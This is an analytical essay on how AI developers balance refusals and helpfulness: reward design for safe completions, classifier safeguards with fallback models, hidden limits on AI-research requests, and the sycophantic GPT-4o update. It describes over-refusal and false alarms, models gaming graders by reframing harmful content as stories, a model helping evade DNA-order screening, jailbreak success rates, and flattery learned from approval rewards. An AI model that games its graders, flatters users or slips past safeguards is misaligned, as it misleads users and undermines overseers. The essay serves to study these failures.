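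The remaining failures were less serious. A grader without access to the policy rated each unsafe answer by how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, it rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. In the controlled pair, safety on these requests was the same and helpfulness rose by about half a point. The reward should make failures less severe, since a general answer that goes slightly too far contains less dangerous detail than a full one.

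### How OpenAI uses the approach in 2026

OpenAI still uses the term "safe completions", which now covers more than written answers. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported safety tests under the heading "Disallowed Content". In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) renamed that section "Safe Completions" and added tests of the actions a model takes as an agent. In October, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) kept both headings for GPT-6.1 Terra.

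The new measure, the safe completion rate, counts answers and actions that the policy doesn't forbid, so even a flat refusal passes. OpenAI tests for unnecessary refusals separately. The training sections of the two full cards describe reinforcement learning only in general terms, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI still multiplies the scores.

The cards do show how the balance has moved in biology. These tests cover the model alone, without any classifiers.

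| Model | Severe requests, safe answers | Dual-use requests, safe answers | Harmless requests, no over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused 30% of the harmless requests. GPT-5.6 almost stopped refusing them and became slightly less safe than GPT-5.4. Astra then cut unsafe answers to severe requests from 5.7% to 0.2%, but refused about one more harmless request per hundred. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both goals across its broader safety tests, but a small trade-off remained in biology. Because the models differ in many ways besides their safety training, the table can't show what safe-completions contributed. The remaining trade-offs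 do show that OpenAI still has to decide how much over-refusal to accept.

OpenAI has also gone back to considering who the user is. Astra applies stricter limits in areas such as eating disorders for users known or predicted to be under 18. OpenAI also trained it with more cautious boundaries for biology and cybersecurity, which OpenAI can switch on in riskier settings. The cybersecurity boundary rules out most dual-use help that the standard policy allows, and OpenAI applies it to accounts it considers higher risk. OpenAI also gives vetted life-science organisations some biology answers that ordinary users can't get. An account's history or a verified employer is better evidence of intent than the wording of one request, and OpenAI could in principle use it to distinguish the nurse from the poisoner, but it has no such evidence about a new user it knows nothing about.

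### When training exploits a grader's mistakes

Safe-completion training combines judgments of safety and helpfulness in one reward, but either judgment can still be wrong on its own. Yuan and colleagues described two reward models in the first version of their paper and one model with two components in a revision four days later. With either arrangement, an error in one score affects the reward, and reinforcement learning favours answers that score well, even if they do so by mistake.

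In the table of invented scores, the full answer about drug doses has a safety score of 0.2. Suppose the grader raises that score to 0.6 when the model puts the same doses into a story about a pharmacist. The reward also rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which is higher than the general answer's 0.54, so training pushes the model to write stories. Testing the grader on answers from the start of training might not reveal the problem.

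Grading mistakes can also cause over-refusal. If the helpfulness grader gives 0.6 instead of 0.3 to a refusal with a stock list of hotlines and professional bodies, that refusal beats the general answer about the drugs. If the safety grader wrongly gives a harmless full answer 0.25, a refusal with alternatives beats it with 0.3. Both refusals would score higher than a flat refusal on OpenAI's helpfulness scale, but the user still wouldn't get the answer.

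Multiplying the scores can also magnify an error they share. General quality often affects the scores graders give, as it seemed to with GPT-4o-mini in the LARA experiments. If polished writing raises both scores by 25%, it raises their product by 56%.

There are two good replies. First, refusal training doesn't avoid the problem, because it also needs a grader to decide whether the model was right to refuse. Multiplying the scores limits some of the harm from grading errors, since an answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward even if its helpfulness is overrated. Second, the human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated graders without seeing the policy, which would be unlikely if GPT-5 had mainly learned to exploit its graders' errors. But 2,000 requests are too few to rule out an exploit that works on rare and dangerous ones. A developer can look for such exploits by having people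 or a different model grade samples throughout training, and investigating when the reward keeps rising but these grades don't.

### Partial answers that add up

A user who gets a general answer can follow it with a series of narrower questions. Suppose five answers each score 0.9 for safety, but a single answer containing all the same information would score 0. A reward based on each answer alone would count the conversation as five successes. OpenAI acknowledges this danger in cybersecurity, where a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools.

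Refusal training doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because a person who breaks a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions would get a full answer to each, as o3's response to the neutral fireworks request suggests. A grader that reads the whole conversation can also lower the score as the pieces of the project accumulate. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about violence and self-harm in which no single message reveals the user's intention, and it runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

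For biological weapons, OpenAI argues that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so frequent refusals and bans would slow the project down even if one answer got past the safeguards. That is plausible for a long laboratory project, but much less reassuring for the drug question, where the poisoner may need only a single number.

A harmless-looking answer can also teach a harmful method. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether models would help someone evade the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. In some cases, it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio warned that this help could still be applied to dangerous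 sequences.

It isn't known whether safe-completion training caused this behaviour. But a reward for useful, safe answers could encourage this kind of mistake, because each answer contains no dangerous sequence and still does much of what the user asked. To give such an answer a low safety score, a grader would have to judge the method as well as the content.

For the most dangerous subjects, a developer could keep a firm refusal and improve only the explanation and alternatives offered with it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes this approach, steering a model's answers towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses. The user loses the partial answers that make safe-completions useful for most dual-use requests, but that seems a small loss for nerve agents and dangerous viruses.

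### Relying on one model's judgment

A single model that weighs helpfulness against safety can also fail without separate safeguards. In SecureBio's test, the versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with production safeguards refused every request, because separate classifiers blocked answers the model would have given. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. The fix took no more than two weeks, but earlier versions in the same model line had passed the test.

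According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that both models in that release had also become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. OpenAI then adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. This partly fixed the problem, but more cautious boundaries tend to leave some harmless users without an answer.

Attackers can also try more than once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone with ten different jailbreaks would have a 59% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from the model alone. Real attempts aren't independent, and these prompts were deliberately difficult, but even a much better model would leave a determined attacker with a reasonable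 chance of succeeding.

OpenAI doesn't rely on the model alone for safety but also runs classifiers around it. It trains the model's biology safety separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. Safe-completion training is therefore a unified way to train only one of the product's layers of protection. A developer that wanted to remove the other layers would need evidence that the model's rare failures are tolerable. For biological weapons, neither OpenAI's experiments nor SecureBio's test provides that evidence.

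## Classifiers around the model and fallback to a weaker one

Anthropic also runs classifiers around its models, and when they flag a request to Claude Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead. A false alarm then does less harm than if the request were refused, which can justify a stricter threshold. But the thresholds Anthropic chose interrupted a lot of ordinary work.

### From written rules to trained classifiers

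*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these filters. The team first writes a constitution, a plain-language list of what the assistant may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, permitted uses include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while prohibited ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals.

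A language model trained only to be helpful then writes requests in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers to them. The team translates and paraphrases these examples, disguises some with known jailbreaks, and has a model invent new ones. It also adds harmless conversations from contractors. If the rules change, the team can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without new human labels.

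The first system had two classifiers. The input classifier checked the request, and the output classifier checked the answer as the model wrote it. After every token, the output classifier estimated how likely the finished answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate crossed a threshold. The user had already seen the text up to that point, so the classifier had to recognise a harmful answer from its opening.

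Sharma and colleagues tuned the two classifiers together. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while the whole system's false alarms stayed within set limits. One limit was an increase of at most half a percentage point on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This avoids the mismatched thresholds described earlier between the two classifiers, but the team still treated the assistant's own refusals as fixed.

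### What the first version cost

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to break it, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours trying to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it impractical as a product.

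For the next version, the team lengthened the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers. The guarded system, with rules that covered only chemical weapons, blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to answer requests rose by 23.7%.

The refusal figure represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The increase was larger for chemistry questions. When the team applied the same methods to the prototype's broader rules, the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%. The breadth of the rules therefore matters at least as much as how well the classifier applies them.

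Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from the contest. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. Participants had written these prompts to get past the classifiers, so the figures are weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary harmful requests.

Even imperfect classifiers could slow a long project. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting full detail on each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting it on all ten would be only 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, and Sharma and colleagues present their own version of this calculation as an illustration.

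### A cheap check before an expensive one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the system in three stages. The first stage replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together because an answer can look harmless until it is read with the request. This change roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses but needed 50% more computing.

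One design puts a classifier that needs less compute in front of a stronger one. The first classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the second. Because the first classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's own internal activity. The model has already computed that activity in order to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores:

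$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a log-odds score, where 0 means a 50% chance of harm. Suppose the probe gives a chemistry answer a score of 2 (88%) and the classifier gives it −3 (5%). The combined score is −0.25 (44%), so a system that blocks above 50% would allow the answer. If either could block alone, the probe would have blocked it. The classifiers form a separate layer around the model, but their scores are combined into a single decision.

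The paper compares the four systems, with the older pair of classifiers as the baseline for computing.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

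The final system refuses about a third less often than the older design, at 0.05% compared with 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' table, though slightly more often than the two intermediate systems. They also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a less close comparison that gives a nearly eightfold drop. The final system's large advantage is that it needs much less computing. It adds less than 1%, assuming the older design still added about 23.7%.

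The team measured the refusal rate in December 2025 with a shadow deployment, in which the system recorded what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The rate was 5 requests in 10,000, including any that should have been blocked.

The evidence on robustness is good but weaker than the table suggests. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over some 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. At the older system's rate, that many attempts would be expected to reveal about 3.7 serious weaknesses, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though only with substantial effort.

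The probe may also help because it makes different mistakes from the main classifier. On jailbreak attempts, its scores agreed less with the main classifier's than another classifier's did, and combining the probe with the main classifier caught more attacks than either did alone. Layers that fail on different requests let fewer harmful ones through, as in the earlier arithmetic on stacked errors. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to let it block requests by itself.

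### Why fallback allows a stricter threshold

Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. They differ in their safeguards. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

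Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal. That is a sound reason for a stricter threshold only if the weaker model is also less useful to an attacker.

Under the threshold rule given earlier, a system should block when the probability of harm is above $C_F/(C_F+C_M)$. With fallback, a false alarm costs only the difference between two answers. But a harmful request also gets an answer, so fallback prevents only the difference in harm. Let $\Delta U$ be the usefulness a harmless user loses by getting the weaker model, and $\Delta H$ the harm prevented when the user is malicious. The system should switch models when

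$$p > \frac{\Delta U}{\Delta U+\Delta H}$$

Suppose a full answer is worth 1 point to a harmless user and the stronger model's help to an attacker does 20 points of harm.

| What happens to a flagged request | Loss if harmless | Harm prevented if malicious | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Weaker model, no help to an attacker | 0.2 | 20 | 1.0% |
| Weaker model, half as much help | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0% |
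| Weaker model, equal help | 0.2 | 0 | Never switch |

The bottom row applies to the question about mixing an opioid with a sedative. Opus 4.8 can presumably give the dangerous amounts as accurately as Fable 5 can, so switching to it would protect nobody unless it refused to. Fallback is much better suited to harm that takes unusual ability, such as designing a virus or breaking into a well-defended network.

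An attack on the fallback model can still succeed. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. This is less alarming than a success against Fable 5.1 itself, but it means Anthropic can't assume that the fallback prevents all harm from flagged requests.

### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

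Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests it deliberately blocks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wide margin catches more of the harmful requests that the classifier scores too low, and it also makes some jailbreaks less effective. If an attacker rewords a harmful request so that its score falls from 30% to 3%, a threshold of 4.8% lets it through, but a threshold of 1% still catches it.

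Events in June tested this reasoning. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. On June 12 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both because it couldn't verify users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and several other models could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. By the formula above, sending those requests to Opus 4.8 prevents almost no harm. The company still trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless coding and debugging. The main benefit was probably reassuring the government, which a calculation based only on misses and false alarms would leave out.

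### Why almost all of biology was off limits

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it went much further with Fable 5 because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and because its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy but might also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

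Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that legitimate and harmful work can look alike. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A skilled attacker can exploit this by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research.

The company estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the launch by weeks or months, so it chose to block almost all biology and let people in other fields use the model sooner. Biology users therefore bore much of the burden of an early launch. Fallback makes that easier to defend, because they still had Opus 4.8, but a student learning about cells gained nothing from the early launch.

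In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked outside and internal experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, fallbacks on biology dropped by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now help with lab results, symptoms, biology lessons and more clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

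Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the 85% as a reduction in fallbacks for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a narrower measure than all biology fallbacks. If 100 of every 1,000 original fallbacks had been research requests that the company still wanted to divert, an 85% overall cut would leave those 100 and 50 false alarms. False alarms would have fallen from 900 to 50, or by 94%. The two measures give the same percentage only if nearly all the original fallbacks were harmless.

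The August announcement gives no miss rates for the old and new classifiers. It says only that the new one still generally triggers for harmful and dual-use research, so an outsider can't tell how much safety, if any, Anthropic gave up. But the drop in false alarms came mostly from clearer rules and better examples, so more preparation could have prevented many of the original ones. Sharma and colleagues had already found that a classifier needs a description of permitted content to avoid blocking too much.

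### False alarms in ordinary work

Security researchers ran into Fable 5's limits almost immediately. tokenkarma.app relays two complaints from a TechCrunch report. Valentina Palmiotti said that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche of Magnet Forensics said it treated a request to write secure code as cybersecurity work.

By Anthropic's own rules, Suiche's example was a false alarm. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

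- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power systems, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system), are normal work for professionals but imitate real attacks.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, mostly help defenders.
- Benign uses include secure coding, debugging and analysing malware.

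The classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two groups. They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests as part of the safety margin. They aren't meant to block benign uses, but Anthropic expects some to fall inside the margin.

Biology users had similar complaints. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and some sessions stopped mid-task. After the August change, one user joked that the model still refused basic biology questions.

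A false alarm can also affect more than one answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. If the original request is still in the conversation, it may trigger another switch. The classifiers also scan files, search results and stored memories, so text the user didn't type can trigger them.

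In the invented figures above, a harmless user loses 0.2 points with each answer from the weaker model. If the user stays on that model for ten more answers after the first, the total loss is 2.2 points, more than twice the loss from one refusal. The on-screen notice reduces this risk, but someone running a long automated task may not see it in time. Anthropic also lets users turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

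Fallback isn't automatic for developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, so a flagged request returns a refusal unless the developer has set up a second model. If Anthropic uses the same threshold for the app and the API, a value that suits app users will be too strict for these developers. In the invented example, the right threshold would be 1.0% for app users and 4.8% for API developers.

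Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any answer appears if its classifiers for biology, distillation or AI development blocked them. The charge is meant to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic says these classifiers have its lowest false-alarm rates, but customers still pay when a harmless request is blocked by mistake.

The interruptions seem to have lost Anthropic some business. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. That is one person's account, and his company benefits when customers use several models.

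In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities still go to weaker models.

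### Benchmark scores that mix two models

Fallback also makes it harder to tell how capable the model is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's set of ten tests, with Opus 4.8 answering roughly 8% of the tasks in its place.

The effect of fallback on scores depends heavily on the subject. On Vals AI's overall index, Fable 5 scored 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

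The GPQA result is also some of the best evidence for fallback. Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions after Fable 5 had declined them. On those questions, the weaker model served users almost as well as Fable 5 would have, and much better than a refusal. But many strong models now do well on GPQA, so it isn't a good guide to harder work.

On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over for some or all of the work. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of switching models. Across all tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%.

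Anthropic provided a cleaner comparison with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same underlying model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. paddo points out that the tasks weren't about cybersecurity, so false alarms caused the 5.1-point gap. This gap is a much more useful measure than the share of sessions with a fallback, because it reflects how much work the safeguards prevented.

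### Limits that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that Anthropic applied without notifying users. Its system card, the safety document published with the model, described limits on requests about developing advanced AI models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for them. Instead of switching models, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective, for example by altering the request or the model's internal activity. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage.

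Anthropic said it restricted this work because recent models could speed up their own development and because using Claude to build competing models already broke its terms of service. Enforcing that rule would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it. The company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The average is low, but the affected organisations could have noticed a large effect. If they sent 1% of all traffic, the limits would have applied to about 3% of their requests. Willison objected to a model silently corrupting its answers to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals, and found the justification too much like science fiction.

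Even someone who accepts the goal has reason to object to secrecy. A researcher can respond to a visible refusal by asking another model, but may build on a deliberately weakened answer or conclude from it that a good idea doesn't work. A false alarm therefore does more harm than it would with a visible refusal, so the classifier should intervene less readily or not at all. Secrecy also hides false alarms from Anthropic, because users can't report an intervention they don't know about. Banks have the same difficulty with synthetic identities, where there is no victim to complain.

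On June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic reversed the policy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement to Wired, in which Anthropic apologized and admitted that "we made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

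Anthropic also said it had hidden the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard and learn from every block, so making one robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could target fewer requests, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false alarms. Hiding the limits does make them harder for attackers to get around. But it helps Anthropic while harming the few users whose answers get worse, and those users can't judge whether the company has made a mistake. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

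### Verified access adds information about the user

Anthropic says that an authorised penetration tester differs from a criminal in who they are and under what authority they work, so it offers looser safeguards to organisations it has checked.

Before Fable 5, Anthropic had already exempted some users from its classifiers. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, it said that it did so after examining whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they followed Anthropic's policies and how well they protected their information. Security matters because somebody who steals a verified account also gets the looser safeguards.

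Elkan's correction for base rates, introduced earlier, shows how much verifying users can help. Suppose a classifier gives a request a 12% chance of being harmful, assuming that 1% of all requests in that field are harmful. If only 0.05% of requests from verified organisations are harmful, the same request from one of them has about a 0.7% chance of being harmful. With a threshold of 1%, the system should divert the request if it comes from an unknown user but answer it if it comes from a verified organisation.

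Verification can also make classifying the remaining users' requests harder. Suppose 100 people ask for help with penetration testing, and 10 of them are attackers. If 60 of the 90 professionals move to a verified programme, the attackers' share of the remaining 40 people rises from 10% to 25%. The best rule for this group is then stricter, even though the 30 professionals in it have done nothing different. They might be students, freelancers or staff at small firms that haven't applied.

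By September 2026, Anthropic had two verification programmes. The Cyber Verification Program covered defensive security work, at first with weaker Claude models. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gave its first participants Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research. Each programme loosens only the safeguards its members need loosened, so a verified biologist doesn't also get help with hacking. At that point only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

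Neither programme would help much with the drug question. A hospital could in principle verify its staff, but a patient at home has no employer to vouch for them. Verification works best when people with a good reason to ask belong to organisations that somebody can check.

### The safeguards on Fable 5.2 and at OpenAI

Anthropic has kept this design for its latest models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the two verification programmes, which Anthropic has recently expanded.

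The published scores give some idea of how much the safeguards still reduce performance. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The company attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened. This 0.7-point gap is much smaller than the 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but that doesn't show that the classifiers improved, because the tests are different. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic lists only the Mythos score, so the performance an ordinary user would get is missing.

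OpenAI also treats sensitive requests differently, but it first checks them more closely. Cunningham and colleagues describe its biology safeguards as a fast classifier that detects biology content, followed when necessary by one that uses more computing. The second check can clear a harmless question before the system acts. When Fable 5 launched, by contrast, a biology topic was usually enough for a user to lose access to the stronger model.

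The companies differ less on verified access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and companies.

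## When product metrics become a training signal or decide a launch

People who dislike an assistant's refusals or interruptions can press thumbs-down or stop using it. The developer can turn these reactions into a reward, so that training favours answers people like, and can also use them to help decide which version to release. OpenAI did both with the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

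### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI often tests many small training changes independently, then combines them into one updated model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, stored memories about each user and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The primary reward had been limiting flattery, but OpenAI didn't say what that reward measured or how much weight each reward had.

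The combined model did well on most offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts and no real users. OpenAI then tried it on a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The company chose to go with the good test results over a few people's impressions and launched the model.

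The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### What employees told reporters

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's own account doesn't mention the higher return rate.

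The reporters also describe a stronger objection than OpenAI does. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had told colleagues that HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement about its hands-on testing, unless the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

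The two accounts also differ on the cause. Within a week of the rollback, OpenAI blamed several changes acting together. Seven months later, the reporters wrote that teams at the company had found a single cause, which was giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

Restoring the previous version didn't solve the whole problem. That version, called GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve the model's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

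OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that the company looks at whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. Sometimes it does, but in a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long trial with 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes. It is still a good reason not to treat a rise in daily use as a benefit, since satisfied and dependent users count equally toward it.

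### How a new reward can reverse a ranking

One user mockingly asked the updated model whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. The table gives invented scores for two possible replies. The developer weights helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, then adds a reward for predicted user approval without changing either weight.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Approval | Total without approval | Approval weight 0.1 | Approval weight 0.3 |
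|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Flattery | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The honest reply scores 0.10 higher than the flattering one on the two original rewards combined. The flattering reply scores 0.5 higher on approval, so it scores higher overall once the weight on approval exceeds 0.10/0.5, or 0.2. At a weight of 0.3, the two original rewards make up only 77% of the total weight.

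The effect on the model's behaviour can be large. Suppose the starting model gives each reply half the time and the penalty for drifting from that model, $\beta$, is 0.05. The best policy gives the honest reply 88% of the time with no approval reward, 73% when the approval reward has a weight of 0.1, and 27% when it has a weight of 0.3.

Testing changes one at a time can miss a shift toward flattery. An approval reward with a weight of 0.1 cuts the honest reply's lead over the flattering one by 0.05. Suppose that a change to memory and a switch to fresher data each cut it by another 0.03. The honest reply still scores higher when the developer tests any one change, but all three together cut its lead by 0.11, and the flattering reply scores higher. A developer could anticipate this by recording how much each change affects the lead, as well as which reply scores higher.

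Flattery may also be easy to learn. Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that reinforcement learning with several rewards improves the simplest one, and that OpenAI's new reward was probably too easy to over-optimise. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. This is always the case with a thumbs-up in ChatGPT, whereas paid annotators who judge answers to other people's questions have less reason to enjoy the flattery.

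### Picking the most popular version also favours flattery

Even without thumbs ratings in training, user reactions would still have influenced the model, because OpenAI also used A/B tests to choose between finished models. Suppose five candidates vary independently in quality and flattery, and both traits have an equal effect on how often users return. If the company picks the candidate with the highest return rate, the winner will on average be 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in both quality and flattery. After five such rounds, each starting from the previous winner, flattery will have risen by about four standard deviations through selection alone.

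This selection is much weaker than training because it makes one choice per update, while reinforcement learning scores a huge number of answers. But it can select for any trait that earlier tests didn't measure. All the finalists in April 2025 had done well on intelligence and safety, and users could then favour the one that flattered them most.

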